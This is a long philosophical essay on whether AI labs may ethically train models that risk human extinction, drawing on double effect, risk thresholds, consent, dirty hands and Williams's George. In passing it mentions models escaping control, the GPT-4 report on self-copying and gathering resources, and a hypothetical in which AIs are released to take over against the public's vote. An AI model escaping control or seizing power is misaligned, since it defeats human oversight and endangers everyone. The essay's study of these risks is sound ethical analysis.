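Training an AI model means running software on many computers, which hardly seems wrong in itself. A critic can describe the same act as exposing eight billion people to a risk of death, which does seem wrong in itself. Since the judgment depends on the description, neither side can win the argument by choosing one.

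It is easier to show that the lab does not intend the harm. If Anthropic's next model turned out harmless, the company's plan to make AI safer would go better than expected.

It is harder to decide whether the danger is a means. A lab attracts customers, recruits and the attention of governments because its models are powerful, and its researchers can study the most capable models because their employer trains them. The plan would fail without that power, but much of that power is also what makes the models dangerous. A model that can work for days without supervision is useful to a customer but would also be harder to stop if it escaped control. Sometimes the danger itself is useful, since a lab can warn more convincingly that AI can break into a power company's network if it has a model that can do so.

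The lab therefore intends to have something dangerous, which is different from intending the harm it may do. A quarry company wants explosives strong enough to shatter rock. Those explosives could also kill the neighbours, but killing them is not part of the company's plan. Similarly, Fouchier and Kawaoka needed a virus that could spread between ferrets, but did not need it to escape.

A researcher might leak a dangerous model, hoping that a small disaster will frighten governments into regulating AI. Like the terror bomber's plan, this one works only if people are hurt. The strict Catholic version of the doctrine forbids killing innocent people this way, even if the new laws saved far more people than the leak killed.

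In nuclear deterrence, it is less clear whether the danger is a means or a side effect. Rotblat wanted a bomb so that Hitler would be afraid to use one, and he hoped nobody would die. But a threat of retaliation works only if the enemy believes someone will carry it out. A lab that wants to make AI safer does not need anyone to believe it would turn its model on the public.

### How close the harm is to the plan

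A terror bomber can try a similar defence. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until the government surrenders. Strictly speaking, then, he does not intend their deaths. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that on such a narrow view of intention hardly any killing would break the rule, because people rarely need a victim's death as such.

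Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms seem so closely connected to what a person intends that we should treat them as intended too, but it is hard to say how close the connection must be. Certainty that the harm will happen cannot be enough, because the tactical bomber is also certain that civilians will die.

Quinn proposed asking whether the plan makes use of the victims. The terror bomber needs his bombs to hit civilians, whereas the tactical bomber has no use for the civilians and would be glad if they were elsewhere. Quinn calls it direct agency when people are harmed because someone deliberately involved them in a plan. He thinks direct agency needs a stronger justification than other ways of causing harm, but he does not rule it out.

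By Quinn's test, most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are like the tactical bomber's civilians. A farmer who has never used a chatbot contributes nothing to a lab's safety research by being in danger. But a company that released an unreliable model to millions of people to learn from the ways it failed them would be using those people. It would need a stronger justification for the harm they suffered, unless they had knowingly agreed to take part.

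McMahan thinks Quinn's test covers too many cases. Suppose you ask your uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and it strikes and kills him. You involved him in your plan and he died, but you did nothing seriously wrong. McMahan would therefore count only plans whose intended effect on a person is itself bad for them, or that the planner believes will cause them significant harm or a high probability of it.

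In a second version, you send your uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him and you will inherit his money. The risk is just as small, but McMahan thinks this is much worse. Intention can therefore matter even when harm is very unlikely. However, this does not help us judge a lab, where nobody hopes for the disaster and the risk is far greater than one in a million.

### When the harm may never come

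The tactical bomber knows that people will die, but most people at AI labs think a catastrophe is less likely than not. The doctrine, in its modern form, may therefore not apply to them. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) describes it as a principle for harms that a person foresees, as distinct from "a general awareness of a risk". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% falls between the two. It is much more definite than a driver's awareness that cars kill people, but Hubinger does not foresee extinction as the bomber foresees civilian deaths.

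Aquinas may have had risk in mind when he wrote about self-defence. Cavanaugh (1995), in *Aquinas and the Historical Roots of Proportionalism*, takes him to be discussing a defender who endangers the attacker's life, with death as one of several normal results. He argues in *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect* that nobody can "risk" the inevitable, so Aquinas's account does not cover certain harm. This reading fits Aquinas's remark that killing "sometimes results" from self-defence. McMahan instead reads Aquinas as allowing a defender to foresee the attacker's death with certainty, and Černý notes that scholars still dispute what Aquinas meant by an effect "beside the intention".

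If Cavanaugh is right, Aquinas's self-defense case is closer to building AI than the bomber cases are. But Aquinas was discussing an attacker, and the people a lab endangers haven't attacked anyone. He also assumed that we must take more care of our own lives than of other people's, which would be a poor reason for a company to endanger everyone.

His next article, on killing by chance, fits the labs better. A man who kills someone accidentally is not guilty if he was doing something lawful with due care, but he is guilty if he was careless, even if the activity was lawful. Modern negligence law is similar, according to *Balancing Acts* (Lyons 2006). If someone risked a harm without intending it, a court asks whether taking the risk was reasonable in the circumstances.

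The encyclopedia entry questions whether a risk someone takes to rescue people is a side effect. Defenders of double effect say that surgeons who perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient foresee the risk but do not intend it. According to the entry, surgeons choose the operation because it is less risky than doing nothing, so imposing that lower risk is their means of trying to save the patient. If so, double effect cannot explain why the operation is permissible.

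This objection applies to a lab that hopes to reach superintelligence first, so that the world faces the lab's 12% risk instead of a rival's 20%. It applies less to a lab that hopes rivals will copy its precautions, because that plan could work even if the lab's own models were never dangerous. But the objection is not conclusive in either case. A surgeon would switch to an operation with no risk if she could, which suggests that she intends the operation and not its danger.

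A small risk of killing someone is usually easier to justify than a certain death. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that the size of the risk matters even when the person does die. In his example, Allie blows up a building to clear a site and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had good reason to think there was only a 1% chance that anyone was there. In another, she heard a voice, which might have been a television, and put the chance at 80%. Bruce dies in both versions, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more seriously in the second.

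One of Lazar's reasons is that the risk Allie accepts shows how little she values a life. If she goes ahead at an 80% risk, she must think that not killing an innocent person is worth at most 1.25 times the benefit of clearing the site. At 1%, she could think it is worth up to 100 times that benefit. Lazar's other reason is that Bruce's safety depends more on luck when others are willing to take large risks with it. He thinks both reasons still count when Allie has to destroy the building to save children in a school next door, so a riskier killing needs a stronger justification even when it is the lesser evil.

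On this view, if the careful lab's system killed everyone, the lab would have wronged its victims more by accepting a 12% risk than by accepting a 1% risk. Lazar judges this by the probability that the person sincerely believed. An employee who sincerely but foolishly thought the risk was 1% would wrong the victims less than a colleague who had estimated it correctly, though the employee might still be to blame for a careless estimate. Pretending to believe the risk was 1%, or talking oneself into it while knowing better, would not lessen the wrong.

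Lazar thinks the wrong grows roughly in proportion to the probability of killing someone. *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty* (2023) argues that we should not expect such a simple relationship. If the paper is right, a lab that halves its risk may not have halved the objection to its work.

### What counts as proportionate

If nobody intends the disaster and no plan depends on it, the remaining question is whether the lab has a grave enough reason to take the risk. The lack of intent alone never justifies causing a harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, however much she regrets the patient's death.

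Cavanaugh reads Aquinas as saying that force is proportionate if it is no more than the defender needs. Someone who could stop an attacker with mace may not use a machete. By this standard, a lab would have to show that its safety work requires a model as powerful as the one it is building. This is close to asking a virologist for the safest experiment that would give the same benefit. The test is quite strict, since labs usually build the most capable model they can and then look for ways to control it.

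Most later writers understand proportion as weighing the good effect against the bad one. A lab that says it is reducing the danger has to weigh a disaster it might cause against one it might prevent, and the result depends on how much safer the lab is than its rivals and how they will react. Cataldo lists other considerations from the Catholic tradition, including how far the harm depends on the act and how strong the duty to prevent it is. Considering these would reopen the disputes about replaceability and about causing versus allowing harm.

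Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, rejects this kind of weighing in most cases because she thinks life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure. She asks instead whether accepting the harm is fair to those who suffer it. In her view, bombing a tiny, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city would be unfair, and she suggests that the attackers ask whether they would still bomb it if their own captured soldiers were held next door.

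Lab staff could answer that they share the risk, since extinction would kill them and their families too. But they also receive salaries and shares that most of the people at risk do not. A more revealing question is whether they would accept the same risk from another company that was equally sure of its own caution. If not, they can hardly expect the public to trust their judgment of themselves.

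Moschella allows comparisons between more and less of the same good, such as five lives and one. She could therefore compare an 18% chance of extinction with a 20% chance, but she could not subtract the medical benefits of AI from the deaths it might cause. Carlsmith's defence of his job relies on the kind of comparison she allows, but Altman and Brockman's appeal to science, medicine and new businesses does not, so it would have to pass the test of fairness.

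Walzer's demand to minimise harm can also conflict with the risk-reduction argument. Suppose the careful lab delays its model to add precautions. The precautions cut the risk of disaster if the lab is first from 12% to 8%, but the delay cuts its chance of being first from 25% to 15%. The lab's overall chance of causing a disaster falls from 3% to 1.2%, but the total risk from all companies rises from 18% to 18.2%, because less careful companies win more often. If the lab's chance of being first fell only to 20%, the total risk would drop to 17.6%, and the delay would satisfy both Walzer's demand and the risk-reduction argument.

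A lab could use this to excuse almost any shortcut. The excuse is better when delay would reduce the lab's influence over how safely others build than when it would only reduce profit, because Walzer expects people to give up benefits like profit. In practice, influence and profit are hard to separate, since a lab uses its revenue to pay for its next model. If a lab sometimes adopts a precaution that lowers its profits without improving its position, that would be one sign that it takes Walzer's demand seriously.

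### Whether intention matters at all

Some philosophers think that intentions matter for judging the person, not for deciding whether the act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to answer that it depends on what he would be intending. In her view, he needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war, not his own state of mind.

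T. M. Scanlon similarly separates using a principle to decide what to do from using it to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man promises to sell you his house, then sells it to somebody who offers more. We may call him selfish, but the sale was wrong because he had promised. Scanlon thinks the terror bomber acts wrongly because a principle of war permits deadly force only when it brings a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and keeps harm to civilians as low as possible. Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory*, also rejects the general ban on intending harm and describes cases in which she thinks terror bombing would be permissible.

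If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the actions of two labs that take the same risks with the same precautions are equally permissible, even if one founder wants to protect humanity and the other wants to be famous. We could still think worse of the founder who wants fame.

Moschella replies that Scanlon has assumed what he needs to explain. Frightening a government into surrender would also be a military advantage, she argues, and he does not show why killing civilians to achieve it is ruled out. She also argues that the tactical bomber, unlike the terror bomber, will choose an hour when few people are near the target and use the most accurate bomb he has. Similarly, a lab that really wants to reduce the danger should be willing to shelve a profitable model that does nothing for safety. Scanlon could accept this second argument, however, because it shows only that intentions are good evidence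 of what someone will do next.

Moschella also uses the trolley case, but makes the one person on the other track a politician. She thinks diverting the trolley is right if the bystander only wants to save the five, and wrong if he also wants the politician dead because of her policies. But it would be strange to tell him to let five people die because one of his motives for diverting the trolley is bad. Scanlon's view seems more plausible here. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher who is partly after money or status does not have to leave a job that makes the world safer.

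Disapproval can also affect what people count as intended. Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people would say he intended to kill the workman to save the flower, but would call the same death a side effect if he had been saving five people. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A critic of the labs may therefore be more likely than a supporter to say that the labs have chosen to endanger everyone, even if both know the same facts.

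Even defenders of double effect accept that people who cause harm as a side effect can deserve as much blame as people who intend it. Moschella discusses two arsonists. Alan takes money to burn down a building, knowing that a person inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill that person by burning down the building. She agrees that Alan is as culpable as Bobby, because he showed callous disregard for the victim's life. The doctrine would therefore do little to excuse a company that ran a serious risk of human extinction mainly for profit.

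Double effect can show that a researcher acts wrongly by leaking a model to cause a useful disaster, but it cannot by itself show whether the careful lab acts wrongly. The lab's intentions, model and precautions are the same whether or not its rivals hurry, but it has a proportionate reason to build the model only if they do not hurry too much.

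## Imposing a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi taking you and your two closest relatives towards a canal bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse, and compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release a new AI model.

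Häggström points to three differences between the driver and Altman, and thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint. We assume we know the chance of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. The possible benefits and harms are also far greater with AI. Finally, the driver asks first, while Altman has asked few if any of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

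The size of the stakes is a less certain guide than Häggström suggests. A 1% risk of death takes about five months of life, on average, from a passenger with 40 years left, in return for five minutes. An AI model with the same risk would take the same five months but might bring a much larger benefit. Extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it also destroys whatever people hoped would outlast them. Even so, a very useful model could be a better trade than jumping the bridge, though its makers would still have to ask the people they put at risk.

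### How much risk is too much

Häggström does not demand zero risk. He would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because crossing a street is far more dangerous than that. The acceptable limit must be somewhere higher. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths.

Häggström thinks this figure deserves serious weight but does not prove that releasing the model would be wrong, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has cautiously estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If we count them, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive. Häggström prefers to leave future generations out of the argument. The problem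 with tiny probabilities hardly arises at Hubinger's 10%.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts a much higher risk. He says his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2%. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

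Aaronson had a single bargain in mind for his 2% figure. Häggström warns against applying it to each release, because every new version of GPT, Claude and Gemini would then be allowed its own 2% risk. After *n* releases, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each would have to carry a risk of less than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

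This calculation treats the releases as independent. If the danger comes from a flaw that all the models share, surviving the first ten releases is some evidence that the flaw is not fatal, and the total risk grows more slowly. But each model is usually more capable than the last, so a good record with weaker models offers only limited reassurance.

Regulators in other industries set numbers for acceptable risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The American nuclear regulator wants a reactor to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from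 other accidents, though it treats this as a goal, not a limit.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade means each person faces about a 1% risk of death a year, 100 times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. The regulators also set their limits with the people near a single plant in mind. A danger to the whole world presumably calls for a stricter limit, because if everyone on Earth faced a "broadly acceptable" annual risk of one in a million from a single source, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

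Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". A careful lab could object that nuclear regulators compare a reactor with no reactor, whereas the lab has to compare itself with a worse rival. But a regulator would refuse both reactors rather than let one company run 100 times over the limit because a more careless company was planning a reactor next door.

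AI has no such regulator, and companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These thresholds specify the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, but not how much danger may remain once those safeguards are in place. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never settled how much risk from AI it will tolerate, and that this has let AI's promoters substitute the logic of an arms race for a limit.

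High-stakes industries also often expect the builder to supply the evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the example of reactor designers, who must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Häggström wants the same burden of proof for AI. Under that burden, a lab that didn't know the risk would have a reason to wait, whereas at present it can release the model anyway. Häggström quotes the report that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in 2023, which found that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and called for further research.

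### Rights and fair exchanges

None of these limits explains why permission matters, or settles whether a lab wrongs anyone if it takes a 3% risk of killing everybody and nothing happens. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes a dispute between Claire Finkelstein, who holds that exposing people to a risk is itself a harm, and Stephen Perry, who disagrees. Perry considers a toxin at work that makes a quarter of the men there ill. Each man either has the characteristics that make him vulnerable or does not, so the 25% reflects our ignorance and is not a further harm to him. But Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can violate people's rights, because they have an interest in others not endangering their basic interests. On either view, a lab that risks everyone's lives may have wronged them even if nobody dies.

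The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a risk must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. If every increase in risk violated rights, nobody could drive through a town without violating them. Yet any cut-off seems arbitrary. Nozick pointed out that people who believe in such rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. If a harm that is sure to happen can violate rights however small it is, it is hard to see why a risk of harm must reach some minimum probability to do so.

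Adding up expected deaths could avoid the problem, but it ignores how the risk is distributed. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. By that measure the first is better, with 0.9 expected deaths rather than one, but many people would think it fairer to share the risk.

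Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to have others put us at risk. Others may override that right if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to our advantage. You may endanger me by driving because I may do the same to you, and we both benefit from being able to drive. Frontier labs have a similar exchange with one another, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot does not endanger them in return. Hansson allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so a lab could offer the farmer better medicine in return. But she would have to actually receive it, and so far the largest gains have gone to investors and employees.

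Steigleder also recognises a limited right to put others at risk, because banning every risky act would leave people with too little freedom. This right covers driving more clearly than training a superintelligence, which is hardly part of ordinary freedom. A lab would have to meet his other principle, which requires sufficient reason for exposing people to harm. A real reduction in the total risk might be such a reason.

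Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue in *Ethical risk for AI* that it matters who decides about a risk, who faces it and who benefits. People who face a risk without a say in it depend on whoever decides, and may come under that person's domination. A lab cannot fully answer this objection by being careful, because people would still depend on its choice to be careful.

### The chance of harm or the harm itself

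Contractualists such as Scanlon think an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They disagree about how to measure a person's complaint against a risk. Suppose a vaccine would save a million children from losing the use of a leg but kill one of them at random. Some contractualists judge complaints ex ante, by each child's prospects before the vaccine is given. Every child is then better off with the vaccine, because a one-in-a-million chance of death is much less bad than certain paralysis of a leg. Others judge complaints ex post, by what actually happens to each child, so the child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child who would have a paralysed leg without the vaccine.

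Both views have drawbacks. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) explains that most public policy becomes hard to justify if actual outcomes count, because nearly every policy will harm someone. If only expected outcomes count, contractualism starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* favours the ex post view because the alternative has implications that many opponents of consequentialism would find very hard to accept.

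The two views differ less about human extinction than about the vaccine. Extinction leaves no survivors, so nobody dies for their sake. If a careful lab reduces the danger from 20% to 18%, everyone's prospects improve, so nobody has an ex ante complaint about the change. Ex post, a victim of the lab's system loses everything, but so would a victim of the rival's system. The choice between the views matters more for a smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered disease that kills a billion people while the survivors enjoy the benefits of AI.

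Extinction also differs from ordinary risks in that it would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. A driver's insurance, by contrast, can pay an injured pedestrian or a dead pedestrian's family. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of justifying risky activities, and argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why we owe it to those who are eventually harmed.

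### Who would have to agree

A patient can usually refuse medical treatment, however good the doctor's reasons. But *Risk Ethics* points out that if a technology that affects everyone needed each person's consent, anyone could veto it. One objector could stop a new road or power station, and people would keep blocking one another's projects. Häggström agrees that this would halt technological progress. He also reports Hansson's view that anything weaker than everyone's individual consent should not be called informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out.

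Häggström therefore wants collective consent through elections in which the danger from AI is a central issue that voters understand. A vote would mean little unless the labs had described the danger honestly and would have to stop if they lost. Even then, Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so they could not consent for most of the people whom American labs endanger. A majority could also accept the danger because it expected most of the benefits, and Hansson's test of fairness would still protect the minority.

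An international agreement would represent more people. Scher and colleagues propose one in which the United States and China lead a halt, with a council that starts with those two members. That might work better than asking every country to approve each decision, but it would leave most of humanity without a direct say. A halt would also burden people who would rather take the risk, though they could reconsider the halt later, which nobody could do after extinction.

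The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. It treats consent separately from safety, so developers would need public support even if every expert thought the technology was safe. The statement does not specify how to measure that support or in which countries.

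More than 50,000 people had signed the petition for a ban on AI superintelligence by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The variety of supporters shows that the concern is widespread, but the signatories are self-selected and so not a representative sample of the public.

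FLI's American poll is better evidence of public opinion. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because someone can want regulation without opposing a race, and others may have had no opinion. Still, the poll gives the labs no grounds to assume that the public has agreed.

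Carlsmith objects to any private company having the power to endanger all of humanity in this way and supports efforts to prevent it, but he joined one such company, Anthropic. This is consistent, since someone can believe that nobody should hold a certain power and still prefer that a careful person hold it for now. But to be consistent, he must then support rules that would take the decision away from Anthropic, including rules that Anthropic dislikes.

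### Everyday risks, delay and rescue

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that people who object to imposing risks are hypocrites, because we may run someone over on the way to work or give someone the flu by talking to them. He also thinks that anyone who argues about which numbers are acceptable has already accepted consequentialism. But a rule can contain a number without coming from adding up harms. For example, one can defend a speed limit as a fair rule between people who all use the road. Everyday risks are also many thousands of times smaller than a 10% risk, and the people who impose them mostly face them too.

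Decker's argument about delay is stronger. He says that everyone now alive will die without advanced AI, and he believes they would accept some risk of death for a chance of immortality. Even a much smaller gain could offset the risk. Someone with 70 years left who accepts a 10% risk of immediate death gains years of life on average if AI adds at least eight years when things go well. Someone with five years left needs only about seven extra months.

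But people could build AI later, when it may be safer. The person with 70 years left can wait 20 years for that, while the person with five years left probably can't. Their interests conflict, so Decker cannot settle the matter for both by imagining what they would say. Parents may also care more about their children's survival than about living forever themselves.

Delay would also lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million deaths, the same number expected from an extinction risk of nearly 0.4%. A year's delay would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, safety researchers would need to remove only about a twenty-fifth of it in that year. Decker would count this differently because he sees extinction as merely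 bringing forward deaths that were going to happen anyway.

The careful lab could instead reply that if its work lowers the total risk, it imposes no risk on balance and needs no more permission than someone who pulls an unconscious stranger from a burning car. Rescuers may act without consent when they have no time to ask, but the labs have had years to ask the public. The public also has only the lab's word that the total risk falls. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also by Hansson, observes that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. That applies here because an error of a few percentage points in estimating how rivals react would mean that the lab's work increases the total risk.

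The reply also fails for the labs as a group. In the earlier example of two labs, each lowers the risk by two points given that the other is building, but together they raise it from 2% to 18%. A government or an international body with power over both labs could stop them. Asking the public could therefore make a safer option available, as well as respecting people's rights.

### Whether utilitarianism hides the problem

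*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, blames the moral beliefs of people in AI companies. It argues that many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. If AIs could be much happier than people, a utilitarian might risk human extinction to create them. In the essay's hypothetical, the public votes to keep humans in control, but utilitarians release AIs that take over anyway.

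This has some force as a criticism of the theory. Total utilitarianism gives consent no weight of its own. A utilitarian can still value consent for its effects, for instance because a lab that must persuade outsiders is more likely to discover its mistakes.

The evidence about the companies is weaker. The essay cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It also lists marriages and friendships between people at Anthropic and leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and people's marriages and friendships don't show what risks they would impose on others. The essay acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction.

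Total utilitarianism can also make people more cautious. On Bostrom's figures, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, which would rule out almost any release that did not prevent a greater danger. The conclusion changes if happy AIs would make up for the lost humans, and that possibility is the essay's concern. Carlsmith takes the long-term future seriously and spent years at Open Philanthropy, yet he states the objection about consent as plainly as any critic of the labs.

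People who aren't utilitarians can also overlook consent. Premise 4 of the risk-reduction argument permits doing what lowers the total chance of catastrophe, without requiring that the people at risk have agreed. Altman and Brockman's appeal to science, medicine and national security also leaves out consent, since the people who would receive those benefits have had no chance to decide whether they are worth the danger.

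## Doing a lesser wrong or refusing to take part

Suppose a careful lab makes catastrophe less likely, but wrongs billions of people by risking their lives without asking them. A utilitarian would say the lab should go ahead and has nothing to feel guilty about. An absolutist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, might tell it to stop. Others think it should go ahead but will be guilty of a wrong if it does. Philosophers call this having dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

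### The politician who orders torture

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. When he goes to the colonial capital to negotiate, he learns that bombs hidden in apartment buildings will go off within 24 hours. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. He gives the order, even though he believes torture is always wrong and said so during his campaign.

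Walzer thinks the politician did what he should have done and also committed a moral crime. The politician is guilty, and he can show that he is still a good man only by admitting it. Feeling sad, as a soldier might about killing in a just war, is not enough. Walzer wants people with scruples to make such decisions, because he does not want anyone to override moral rules too quickly or too often.

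A utilitarian might reply that guilt is merely useful, since people who feel guilty about breaking rules break them less often. Walzer doubts that people who accepted this explanation would still feel guilty, because a politician who was convinced that he had done nothing wrong would have no reason to.

Walzer also discusses firing squads in which some of the rifles hold blanks and nobody knows which. If the execution is justified, the blanks spare shooters who have done nothing wrong some distress. But suppose a shooter believes that the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for some overriding reason. Walzer concludes that if he is comforted by the thought that his rifle may have held a blank, he did not hold that belief seriously. An engineer at a lab with 2,000 staff can find similar comfort, because nobody may ever know whose work made a fatal model possible. By Walzer's test,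 engineers who believe that their lab is wronging the public should take no comfort from the difficulty of tracing their own share.

### Conviction and responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, the sociologist Max Weber contrasts two ways of deciding what to do. People who follow an ethic of conviction (also translated as "ethic of ultimate ends") do what they believe is right, and if the results are bad, they blame the world or other people's stupidity. People who follow an ethic of responsibility answer for the results they could foresee, including those caused by ordinary human failings.

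Refusing to work at an AI lab can follow from Weber's ethic of responsibility as well as from his ethic of conviction, and people who join a lab may not meet the ethic of responsibility. A researcher who resigns because she expects her work to speed up the race is answering for foreseeable results. A founder who counts on rivals to copy his precautions may be assuming more goodness in them than Weber would allow.

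Weber thought there were some things a responsible politician would not do, even for the sake of a good result. He was moved by mature people who feel responsible for the consequences of their actions and yet reach a point where they say, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He concluded that the ethic of conviction and the ethic of responsibility complement each other. As Walzer complains, however, Weber does not say where the point of refusal is.

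### Whether the guilt is real

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the philosopher Kai Nielsen argues in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) that people who take horrible measures to avoid something worse are not guilty of moral crimes. They face two evils and should choose the lesser. They will feel guilty, but that does not make them guilty. On this view, Walzer's politician has reason only for regret.

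Eggert (2023) replies in *Dirty Hands Defended* that an act can be permissible on balance and still wrong someone. In the trolley case, a bystander kills one person to save five. That person had a right not to be killed and did nothing to lose it. The bystander's justification is the good of saving the five, which has nothing to do with that right. Eggert therefore thinks that the right remains intact and that the bystander may owe an apology and amends.

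Such debts do not quite prove guilt. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker should pay for the damage, but few people would call the break-in a crime or a moral wrong. Nielsen could therefore accept that such debts exist and still deny guilt. For a lab, the practical difference may be small, since on either view it can owe something to the people it endangers.

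### What the guilty should do

Walzer compares three accounts of people with dirty hands. Machiavelli's prince needs only to succeed, and others then tend to forget his crimes. Weber's politician suffers inwardly for the rest of his life. Walzer distrusts this suffering because the politician decides for himself how much to suffer, and may be a hypocrite. He prefers the account in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill for their cause and then accept execution.

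Walzer thinks Camus exaggerates a sensible idea. Someone who breaks the law for reasons of conscience may accept the punishment, and someone who breaks a moral rule for the public good should likewise be willing to accept a definite penalty. After the penalty, the person's hands are as clean as they can be. But Walzer admits that hardly anyone has the authority to punish a politician for this kind of wrong.

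Critics think punishing a politician is unfair if the wrong was necessary, and hypocritical if the public wanted it done. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze puts more weight on repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a democracy's leaders and citizens all owe the victims restitution, including citizens who opposed the decision.

AI researchers have come closest to meeting the demand for confession. Carlsmith wrote that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should face the part it could play in human extinction. Walzer would want more, because confessing takes little sacrifice from someone who keeps the job and the shares. Since nobody could receive compensation after extinction, a lab that owes anything for that risk has to pay people it has endangered but not yet harmed. To accept punishment, it would have to support laws that let a court or regulator penalise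 it even when it believed it had acted for the best.

### George's refusal

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist is not keen on chemical warfare either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides. He adds that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

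George's reason for accepting the job would be a small-scale version of the risk-reduction argument. Williams says that under utilitarianism, taking the job is obviously right. In his other story, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain says he will free the others if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks that even someone who decides that Jim should shoot may doubt that this is obvious.

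One of Williams's objections is that utilitarianism ignores the special responsibility we each have for our own actions. If only results matter and George refuses, he is as responsible for the weapons the keener chemist develops as he would be for weapons he developed himself. Philosophers call this negative responsibility, and Williams thinks it makes us answer for too much of what other people do, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) explains.

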